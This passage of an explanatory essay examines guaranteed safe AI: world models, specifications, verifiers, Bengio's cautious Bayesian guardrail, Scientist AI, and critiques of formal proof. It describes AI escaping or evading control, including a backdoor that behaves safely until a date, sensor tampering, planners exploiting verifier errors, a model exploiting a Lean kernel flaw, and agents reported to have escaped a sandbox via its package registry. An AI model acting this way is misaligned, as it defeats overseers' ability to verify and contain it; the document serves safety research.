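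One commenter doubted Carroll's claim, but his stronger objection was that the fundamental laws don't provide usable models. Calculating the behaviour of everyday objects from quantum field theory would take far too much computing power. Engineers instead use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, often based on measurements. The commenter argued that someone who knew the fundamental theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms ice takes under pressure. Another commenter replied that scientists know how quantum theory reduces to chemistry and then to fluid mechanics, and what they leave out at each step. But he said he probably agreed with the first commenter about formal verification.

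Omohundro had a better reply, which was that a proof doesn't require a simulation. His example was a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m and the spring has stiffness k, then ma = −kx, where x is the distance from the resting point and a is the acceleration. If v is the velocity, the energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

and it changes at the rate v(ma + kx). The bracket is zero, so the energy stays constant. Since ½mv² is never negative, ½kx² can't exceed E, and the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, that is 10 centimetres, however long the weight swings.

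The constant energy is an invariant, like the robot's distance from the line. Friction only reduces the energy, so the 10-centimetre limit still holds for a real spring. But somebody who keeps pushing the weight adds energy, and the limit then fails unless the model accounts for how much energy they can add. That amount is hard to know in a contest with a superintelligence. A commenter also doubted that complex neural networks have such neat invariants. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that a system stays within set limits.

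Omohundro offered bridges as evidence that engineers already have good enough models. He said they could write their design rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and anyone could then confirm that a bridge designed by AI obeys them. A critic replied that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and thought he could easily design a bridge that followed every rule and still collapsed. Omohundro accepted that current rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, and said models would have to allow for things like sabotage while the steel is being made.

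In the discussion of the post he wrote with Goldhaber, Omohundro said that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. The most secure infrastructure would have to resist any agent that obeys the laws of physics. The argument that no intelligence can break through depends on this class, which is the widest and the hardest to model.

One of the 14 projects Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed is small enough to be a good test. It is to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, bet $10,000 against $1,000 that this would not happen. One of that paper's authors accepted. To win, the author needs a verified design and at least three manufactured locks by the end of 2026. Experts who have seen the design must then try to pick the lock and fail by the end of 2027. The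 author had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and, after seeing none, put the chance of winning below 10%. This is weak evidence about whether such a lock is possible, but it suggests that few people were trying to apply proof to physical devices.

### Protecting infrastructure from AI

One commenter asked Omohundro whether he was claiming that people could prove a system like the human brain would always act safely. He answered that he was focused on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. He wanted software without security holes, hardware that does not leak secrets, and social institutions that resist manipulation. He said designers should prove that no adversary in a specified class can break specified safety criteria, such as keeping cryptographic keys secret. Protected hardware could then limit how much computing power an AI gets and whether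 it can copy itself.

This is more modest than some of the language of 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that anyone who wants to be sure their AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should run only versions that provably obey those requirements. Proving that an AI never lies requires a formal definition of lying, which probably means defining what the AI believes. Neither definition is needed to prove that a chip refuses unsigned programs. They also proposed the modest aim in the 2023 paper, arguing that work could start on cybersecurity before anyone knew how to specify "don't harm humans".

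Omohundro's 2025 essay develops the modest version by proposing a software "harness" that checks an AI's proposed actions against formal safety rules before carrying them out. He wants people to write the rules but not make individual decisions, because they think too slowly to supervise a powerful AI and it could bribe, blackmail or deceive them. He acknowledged that AI was not yet good enough at generating verified code to affect the software industry, though it was improving rapidly.

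The change of aim helps answer an objection from people who also fear superintelligence. On the website If Anyone Builds It, the page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers no. It argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible, even in principle, because any such proof could rest on a mistake about how the world works. The designers of a chip that refuses unsigned programs could also make mistakes, but they need to be right about much less of the world.

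Protected infrastructure constrains only the AIs that depend on it. A commenter pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own machines underground or in space, a problem Omohundro called "potentially huge". The stable future he envisions requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the period before then to be the most dangerous. The modest aim is easier to prove than good behaviour, but it would give full protection only if almost everyone adopted it.

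### Somebody else's database

Another commenter, who strongly supports proof-carrying code, argued that proving a program secure is very different from proving it harmless. Programmers can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. More ambitiously, they might prove that it always does what they want, whatever input an attacker sends. But suppose the program uses the internet, and a server somewhere runs an old version of MySQL, a common database program, with an undiscovered bug that corrupts data after a particular series of ordinary requests. The commenter doubted that anyone could prove the program would never send that series.

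The two claims can be written side by side:

- **Secure:** for every input that P can receive, P behaves as its specification requires.
- **Harmless:** for every system S that P can reach, and every series of messages that P can send to S, S still works properly afterwards.

The programmers have the full text of P, so they can reason about everything it might do. To prove that P is harmless, they would also need the full text of every S, including software that its owners keep secret. Forbidding P to send any messages would make it useless for most purposes. A list of approved messages would not be enough, because the bug responds to messages that look normal.

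Software is the easy case, as the commenter noted, because somebody can copy the server and reproduce the bug exactly. Proving that a piece of DNA will do no indirect harm in a human body is the same kind of problem, but nobody has a complete description of the body.

Omohundro's infrastructure plan suggests an answer, which is to repair the server. If the server's owner used a database proven to resist corruption by any series of requests, other people's programs would no longer need to be proven harmless to it. Goldhaber and Omohundro want to expand this "formally safe zone" system by system, so that each designer has to prove only that their own system is secure. They hope that AI will soon make such replacements quick and cheap.

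Verification works for things people can redesign, such as databases, chips and locks. But nobody can replace the human immune system with a verified version, or prove that a voter will resist every possible argument. To protect people from dangerous DNA or manipulation, a gatekeeper has to stand between them and the AI, and somebody has to decide what it should let through.

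## The view that AI should carry a guarantee relative to a stated model

People need a reason to trust the rule a gatekeeper uses to decide what to let through. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI to put in writing a world model, a safety specification and a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. Developers would bear the burden of proof once a system passes some threshold of risk or capability, much as makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants already do. Dalrymple and colleagues demand less than Tegmark and Omohundro did in 2023, because a reliable limit on the probability of harm would be enough, even without proof that harm is impossible.

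### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model, a specification and a verifier produce the guarantee, and they have to meet three criteria:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier guarantees, in quantitative terms, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may take the form of a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, an asymptotic guarantee (one that holds in the limit of unlimited data or computing) or something comparable.
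- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it overestimates the range of what could happen.

A societal risk curve is one way to write down acceptable risk. It sets the maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Outsiders can read such a curve and object to it, which they can't easily do with a secret training process. Dalrymple and colleagues count this openness to democratic oversight among the main benefits of their approach.

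An appendix gives the definition in symbols. The system's policy, π, is the rule that turns its observations into actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permitted range. For the warehouse robot, ψ could be the probability that it stays at least a metre from the line all day, and the permitted range could be 0.999999 to 1.

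The model returns a set of distributions because some uncertain events have no known probabilities. The robot's model allowed any step of up to 1 metre without assigning a probability to each length, and the proof covered them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, since a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. A warehouse model could allow each worker to move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, and the verifier would have to check every case. A robot that allows for the worst movement of everyone nearby is less useful, because it will spend much of its day standing still.

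The definition is much broader than the phrase "provably safe" suggests. It covers a proof that the robot never comes too close, or that the probability of it doing so is at most one in a million per day. It also covers an estimate of the risk that approaches a correct bound as the computer keeps running. This last guarantee is the weakest, because the estimate may still be badly wrong when somebody has to decide whether to switch the robot on.

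### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
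| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested for whether it gives enough credence to models people made | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proven to be sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks recognise some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
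| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states too |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known figure for how much remains unchecked |
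| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. At levels 6 and 7 the search would eventually cover everything, but after a week of searching nobody can tell how much is left. The paper's definition of "guaranteed safe" accepts asymptotic guarantees, so a system could meet it without having what the paper calls a strong guarantee.

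The scale for world models looks odd because neither the top level, level 5, nor the bottom level has a model. At level 5, no fact about the world could affect whether the specification is met. For example, a program can satisfy a rule that it never outputs a certain sequence of DNA letters regardless of what anyone does with the letters afterwards. Few rules about harm to people could be this independent of facts about the world.

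A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. A person can read the warehouse robot's proof in a minute, so its verifier is at level 10, but its specification covers only one limited property and is at level 3. Its world model is harder to rate. Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand to reach level 4 or 5. That seems generous, since the robot's model was written by hand and a wet floor was enough to make it wrong. They allow a system to mix levels, for example by using very strong models of its own sensors and weaker ones of how people behave.

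Developers could try to make the AI's own policy readable and verify that policy instead of modelling the world. Tegmark and Omohundro propose this when they call for AI to write its skills down as code. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this could also provide a quantitative guarantee, but suspect that a world model will often be simpler than a policy. The rules of chess, for instance, are much less complex than a policy that plays chess well. Chess favours their case, though, because people invented its rules and kept them short. Nobody has a rulebook for an economy, and a policy for trading in one might be simpler than a model of it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say it is an empirical question which approach is easier in a given field.

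### Why tests are not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues value tests for finding faults, but doubt that passing them can show a dangerous system to be safe enough.

Part of the difficulty is the number of tests required. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving its first million miles without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is lower than one in a million miles, engineers need about three million miles without a failure, since (1 − 10⁻⁶)^3,000,000 is about 0.05. To show that it is lower than one in a billion with the same confidence, they need about three billion miles.

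Engineers can reduce the work by testing parts separately. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same person once in a million, and a few thousand trials of each detector are enough to support that figure. But if fog blinds both, they will often fail together, and trials in sunshine would not reveal this.

More testing doesn't help when the situations that matter differ systematically from the tests. Conditions change over the years, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to speed this up by altering the world it works in. Attackers may also be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs, and some backdoors are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers them.

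As Ammann warned, the system may also hide its faults until testing is over. Suppose an AI checks the date and acts safely until 1 January 2030. Unless someone changes the clock, it will pass every safety test in 2027, no matter how many are run.

These arguments are convincing against relying on tests alone. They don't establish that a world model will do better, because building one also depends on observations, which can mislead too. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a safety case may combine experiments with theory, and that a better theory of how neural networks generalise would let developers conclude more from each test. But they expect model-based methods to become necessary at around "ASL-3", a category in Anthropic's 2023 safety policy for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy.

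### Gatekeepers, monitors and backups

In the scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, each of the AI's proposed outputs takes effect only if a verifier approves it. A hidden date check that turns the AI hostile in 2030 would be very hard to find inside a neural network, but the verifier doesn't have to find it, because the AI's harmful proposals should fail verification like any others. As with proof-carrying code, nobody has to understand or trust the AI itself.

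An output might be a single action, a plan for the next hour or a complete controller for a machine. *AI and World Models* (2026) distinguishes run-time from build-time guardrails, both of which depend on a world model. A run-time guardrail repeats the safety argument every time the AI is used. It can use current facts, such as where the workers are standing, but it has to finish before the action is due. A build-time guardrail completes the argument before anyone uses the device, which can take weeks, and must cover every situation the device could encounter.

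Since the model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues want the system to check for signs of error while it runs. In the warehouse, a monitor could measure every step and override the AI's controller after any step longer than 1 metre. The monitor catches the error in time if the robot slides while it is still 15 metres from the line, but if the only wet patch is 2 metres from the line, the monitor detects nothing until a slide has left the robot half a metre away. A monitor therefore works best when small, harmless errors come before dangerous ones.

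Something has to take over when the monitor raises the alarm, because switching the system off is not always safe. A self-driving car, for example, can't shut down its controller on a motorway. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a trustworthy backup that brings the system to a safe state. In their car example, the backup keeps to a smaller core of safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. On an icy road, it might only try to stop the car without hitting anybody, even if that means not reaching the destination.

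Operators can also limit how long an approval lasts. A controller might get permission for one shift, after which it has to pass verification again or hand over to a safe mode. The verifier then has fewer possible futures to check, and the world has less time to depart from the model. But some harm takes longer than a shift to appear. A plan can obey every rule during the shift and still leave people with only bad options afterward, unless the specification also restricts the state in which the plan may end.

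### Deciding when theories disagree

So far, people have had to supply the world model. Bengio would rather have a machine learn many theories from data and track how plausible each one is. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues looked for a limit on the probability of harm that holds even though nobody knows which theory is true.

They compare the problem to a committee of wise people, each with a theory of the world that fits the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows who. A majority vote could go wrong if the right member is in the minority. If the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the right member's. In practice some theories fit the evidence better than others, so the system uses Bayes' rule to weigh each theory in proportion to its initial plausibility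 times the probability it gave to the observed data.

Suppose two theories remain, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. The favoured theory gives a proposed action a 0.001 probability of causing harm, and the other gives it 0.2. The average, weighted by credence, is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

while the cautious maximum is 0.2. If the operator blocks every action with a risk above 0.05, the action passes when the gatekeeper uses the average and fails when it uses the maximum.

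Both rules are defensible. If one of the theories is right, the actual risk is either 0.001 or 0.2, so averaging allows an action with a 10% chance that its risk is four times the limit. The cautious rule avoids this, but forbids an action that is 90% likely to be almost harmless. That seems too strict if the worst result is a broken window, but may be justified if the action could kill thousands of people.

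The cautious rule also needs a test for which theories are plausible enough to count. Bengio and colleagues rank them by credence and choose a number α between 0 and 1. A theory counts if its credence is at least α times the combined credence of itself and every theory ranked above it. In the example, the less favoured theory has credence 0.1 and the combined total is 1, so it counts only if α is 0.1 or less. With a large α, the cautious rule can be more permissive than the average. If the operator sets α to 0.2, only the favourite remains, the maximum falls to 0.001 and the action passes.

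The proof shows how small α has to be. As data arrive, credence in the true theory may fall through bad luck, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by this credence never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, credence in the true theory always stays at or above δ times its starting value, p. If α is smaller than δ × p, the true theory is then always included when the maximum is taken, so the maximum is at least as high as the true risk. This holds for every action and at every time, without assuming that the data come from an unchanging source.

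Suppose the operator wants 95% reliability, so δ is 0.05. If the true theory started with a credence of 0.1, α must be below 0.005. If it started as one of a million equally plausible theories, α must be below 0.00000005, and a great many strange theories can then block an action. The operator doesn't know which theory is true, so they may not know its starting credence or how small to make α. If the true theory isn't among the candidates, the theorem doesn't apply.

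Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from an unchanging source. After enough observations, the gatekeeper need only consult the theory with the largest product of credence and predicted harm. In the example the products are 0.0009 and 0.02, so the gatekeeper would again use the predicted harm of 0.2 and block the action. But the theorem gives the operator no way to know when there have been enough observations, so its guarantee is closer to level 6 than to level 8 on the verifier scale.

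### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tried these rules in a simulated game with a ten-armed slot machine. The agent knows which of ten features each arm has, but not which features add to the reward. A hidden list determines that, and an arm's reward is the number of its features on the list, plus random noise. The agent favours arms that it expects to give high rewards, but if a reward is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory that the agent can test by playing. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each guardrail.

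When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely intervened and the machine often exploded. For values in between, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than simple averaging. At high α it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees 95% reliability only if α is below about 0.00005, which is probably well within the range where the guardrail rejects nearly everything. The game therefore supports the theorem but doesn't yet show that it is useful. One small game can't show how the rule would perform elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems.

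Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed actions with a risk of up to 10%. Twenty-five actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The limit on each action therefore has to be far stricter than the risk people will accept over the whole period.

The cautious rule has a clearer advantage when the AI might tamper with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. While the sensors work, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If α is small enough, the rule will very probably take both into account. The gatekeeper can then block the first attempt to disable a sensor, provided that this counts as harm under the theory about actual harm. A system that relied on a single best theory might have picked the one about recordings.

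Two of the other open problems are particularly serious for a real gatekeeper. A complete theory of the world is too large to compute with, so the gatekeeper would have to work with partial explanations. It would also estimate credences with a neural network, and the agent proposing actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals that could judge the risks of any action. Such a system would need to know a great deal, and might itself be dangerous if it had goals. They hope it can become better at explaining and predicting without acquiring an agent's reasons to deceive people or seek power. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train a world model and an inference machine from scratch to approximate Bayesian credences. The system could help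 with research or act as a guardrail for an agent built by someone else.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. It started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He said the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which means training it on the scale of the most advanced AI. LawZero aims to demonstrate the method well enough that donors, governments or AI companies will pay for training at that scale.

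LawZero's main recent result is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions, is unlikely to develop hidden goals. The argument depends on what the Predictor learns from and what its training rewards.

Language models learn by imitating text, much of it written by people with their own aims. LawZero would first rewrite the text to separate claims from facts. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The training data would record that the company made the statement, and the Predictor would have to estimate from all the evidence how likely the product is to be safe. Someone who asks about the product should then get this estimate rather than an imitation of the company.

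The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. For example, if the system publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail this month, customers may rush to withdraw their money and the bank may fail as a result. A developer who rewarded forecasts for coming true would teach the system to cause what it predicts. LawZero would score the Predictor only against a fixed set of data. The Predictor could still predict the effects of its own answers, but separate, auditable code would decide whether to release those answers.

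That code compares the odds of a specified harm if it releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. The odds are the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The code withholds any answer that raises the logarithm of the odds by at least a set amount. If that amount is the logarithm of 2, it withholds answers that at least double the odds. On this measure, raising the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts about as much as raising it from 10% to 18%.

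Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, it would raise the odds of the harm by more than an acceptable amount. Their theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound holds because the dangerous share of every group starts at R or less and grows at most C-fold, so it can't exceed C × R in any group, or overall.

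The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors. If a plot needed 40 wrong answers, and each error independently had a 50% chance of helping it, the chance that all 40 would help is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But a neural network's errors are seldom independent, and one false belief can distort many answers in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training doesn't reward the Predictor for causing harm, so only an accident could make it favour the dangerous kind. That is plausible, but they admit that consequence-invariance is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour.

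The guarantee is again relative to a model. Bengio and colleagues measure danger by the credences an ideal reasoner would form from the training data, and they leave open whether those data contain enough to recognise every relevant hazard. Their scheme also requires people to specify the harm. They write that specifying it well enough to withstand an optimiser would arguably "already solve the alignment problem", though they think the scheme can work with an imperfect specification. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, several Predictors interacting or the safety of agents built on top of one. Bengio and colleagues also describe what rewriting the training data must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it.

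LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", but its title omits those conditions.

### One layer among several

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accurate world models, precise specifications and verification at scale are all difficult. An appendix to their paper formally defines harm. Under this definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a default and some alternative would have led to a better one. They call this only a starting point, and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

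They therefore recommend a portfolio of approaches. Since nobody knows when AI will reach each level of danger, they want developers to have the best available protection at any time, which means running inexpensive tests now while research on stronger guarantees continues. They also think partial successes, such as location limits on chips, remote off-switches and verified sensors, would be useful even if nobody ever manages to model a city.

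They also call for defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several layers of protection. *AI Safety* gives Scientist AI a similar role, as one of several overlapping guardrails. For example, before an agent installed a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the likely benefits and harms, and other safeguards would still apply if its estimate was wrong.

How much safety the layers add depends on whether they fail independently, as it did for the two pedestrian detectors. If a car's gatekeeper, monitor and backup all use the same wrong figure for braking distance on ice, the car may be no safer with three layers than with one.

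## The view that proof renames the remaining risk

If a car's three layers of protection rely on the same wrong figure for braking distance, every proof about them can be valid and the car can still crash. Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect this sort of failure to be common. They argue that people who used to worry about a system doing harm will instead worry that its world model is wrong or its specification is incomplete. Residual risk is the risk left after a safety measure, including the risk that the measure's own assumptions are false, and it may be nearly as large as the original risk.

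Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the unpickable lock, told supporters of the approach in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs and has about a million users. In his experience, the problems lie in the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Developers who have a proof must still convince others that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent that time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem.

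### Proofs about symbols

Andrew Dickson made a fuller case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Mathematicians prove things about symbols and rules, not about physical objects such as drones. Engineers can calculate how likely a drone is to crash, but Dickson calls the result an estimate, because it depends on approximations and on measurements of past flights. Nobody has proved that a drone can't crash or that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox, although Dickson says such a proof would be worth a great deal of money even if AI did not exist.

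Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of flaws in its own code. They proved nothing about the descent, and a defective transistor could still have stopped the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. If verification removed all of the software risk, the failure rate would fall from 50% to 40%.

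These figures are rough averages over very different missions, and a fall of ten percentage points would be well worth having. But the example shows that a proof's value depends on how much of the danger lies in the part it covers. Faulty code may be most of the danger in a program that guards cryptographic keys, but it is probably a small part of the danger in an AI that advises a government.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them. Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't make smallpox. The staff can run the proof through a checker, but the proof is about the design. To confirm that their machine matches the design, they would have to look for manufacturing defects and hidden backdoors, perhaps by taking it apart. The manufacturer might reasonably object, because anyone who can inspect a machine that closely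 can also learn how to attack it. Chatbot users are worse off, because they see only text arriving over the internet and can't tell which program wrote it. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection.

This weakens one of the better reasons for wanting proof. Two rival governments could each check the other's theorem with their own software, but they still would not know which programs the other's data centres were running. Tamper-detecting chips would help if both sides trusted the factory that made them. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, recommends attaching a proof, possibly a short cryptographic one, to each output of a system to show that the output complies with a formal policy. A user could check such a proof without seeing the machine, but it would cover only that output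 and not anything else the machine was doing.

### Adding up what can go wrong

A short calculation makes the critics' claim exact. Suppose a developer has proved that the chance of harm is at most b, provided that the world model is right, the specification captures the harm, and the deployed system is the one in the proof. If harm occurs anyway, either all three conditions held or at least one of them failed. Therefore

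chance of harm ≤ b + m + s + i

where m is the chance that the model is wrong, s the chance that the specification is wrong, and i the chance that the implementation differs from the system in the proof.

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Its developer proves that a new version never will, so b is 0. Independent experts put m at 3%, s at 2% and i at 1%, so the chance of disaster could be as high as 6%. Another developer offers a measure that cuts the risk to 5% but comes with no proof. The second measure may leave less risk, even though "never" sounds much better than "5%", especially to people prone to pseudocertainty.

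The proven system's risk may be lower than 6%, which is only an upper limit. The failures can overlap, though this makes little difference here. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 5.9%. More importantly, a false assumption need not lead to harm, as when the warehouse robot slides on a wet patch far from the line. If only half of the failures ended in disaster, the proven system would carry a risk of about 3% and would be the better choice. The 5% is also an estimate, based on tests or judgement, and could be wrong too.

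The critics' slogan leaves out the part of the risk that a proof removes. Suppose that 4 of the original 10 percentage points came from mistakes in the controller, and the other 6 from the possibility that its designers had misjudged the world or the goal. A valid proof eliminates the 4 points, so the slogan is true only of the other 6.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that the program that checks the proof and the mathematical theory in which it is written also have to be right. Tegmark and Omohundro are correct that no intelligence can prove a false theorem, but a faulty checker can accept an invalid proof. Lean, the language in which Omohundro hoped engineers would write their rules for bridges, has had such faults. In 2026 its developers fixed one in the kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid, after an OpenAI model helped to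 find it. A later release fixed three more, which OpenAI had found by having AI attack the system. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to prove "False" in two different ways. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an AI that kept such a flaw secret could have obtained a certificate for any program.

There are good ways to guard against errors in a proof checker. People can run each proof through a second checker that another team wrote, prove the checker itself correct, or keep it short enough to read, like the 300-line checker for Metamath.

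The theory is much less of a worry. Suppose a theory proves that a program never does some forbidden thing, but the program does it on some input after some number of steps. Anyone could write out that run as a proof, in the same theory, that the program is unsafe, so the theory would contradict itself. The conclusion of such a safety proof is therefore true as long as the theory is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency, but mathematicians accept the same limitation in their own work.

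A security proof, unlike a theorem in pure mathematics, has to match a deployed machine, and as Kang and Kim note, an adversary tests that match. Their example is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from an isolated environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents got out through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access. Nobody had proved the environment secure. A proof of containment would have needed a complete list of routes to the outside, because a monitor can contain a program only if every route passes through it. If the list had omitted the registry, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

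### Small errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated doubts about the world model and included them in the formula that gave the warehouse robot a guaranteed safety probability of 0.37. If the model has a chance ε of error on each step, that probability is (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, which falls quickly as n grows even when the model is very good.

| Chance of a model error per step | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
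|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

A gatekeeper that makes one decision a second reaches 10,000 steps in less than three hours. To keep the figure at 0.99 for a year, its model could be wrong no more than about once in three billion steps. People would have to establish that rate by observation, and they would face the same difficulty as with test miles for self-driving cars, because they would need more than nine billion error-free observations. One machine would take about 300 years to collect them. A thousand machines could do it in under four months, if they all worked in the same conditions as the gatekeeper being assessed.

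The formula is pessimistic in counting every model error as a disaster, but it can be too optimistic about the chance of avoiding errors. It requires ε to limit the chance of an error on the next step given that there has been none so far, and an average rate doesn't ensure this. Suppose a dripping pipe wets exactly one spot, in an unknown place, on a route of 10,000 steps. The average error rate is 1 in 10,000, but the robot's chance of finishing the route without an error is zero, not 0.368. The average alone guarantees only a 1 − nε chance of avoiding errors, which is 0.9 for 1,000 steps and zero for 10,000.

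One response is to ask for guarantees over shorter periods. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simple one stands by. The verifier checks only that, over the next few steps, the system stays in a state from which the simple controller could rescue it. Short approvals don't reduce the total risk by themselves. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, an approval for 100 steps holds with probability 0.99, but a hundred consecutive approvals all hold with probability 0.37, the same as one approval for 10,000 steps. The benefit comes from taking new measurements between approvals and stopping if the measurements disagree with the model.

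### Choosing the plan that slips through

So far the errors have been bad luck. A planner that searches through many options can find them much more often than luck would.

Suppose that, because of flaws in its world model, a verifier wrongly approves one plan in 10,000. Someone who submits a single plan chosen at random has a 0.01% chance of getting a dangerous one approved. Now suppose an AI planner submits 10,000 plans. If the errors are independent, the chance that the verifier wrongly approves at least one is

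1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The planner then carries out whichever approved plan gets the goods across the warehouse fastest. Keeping away from people slows a robot down, so a plan that keeps its distance in the model but not in reality will tend to be faster. If the verifier has let such a plan through, the planner may well choose it. The risk has risen from 0.01% to as much as 63%, even though the verifier is no worse. The planner does not have to be hostile, or to know that the model is wrong. A planner that searches more widely is more dangerous, since the figure would be about 10% with 1,000 plans and almost 100% with 100,000.

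The errors may not be independent. If all 10,000 plans are slight variations on one route, they will probably be safe or unsafe together, and the chance that any of them is wrongly approved could be far below 63%. But if the model leaves out wet floors and the shortest route crosses the wettest part of the building, the fastest plans will be wrongly approved much more often than one time in 10,000.

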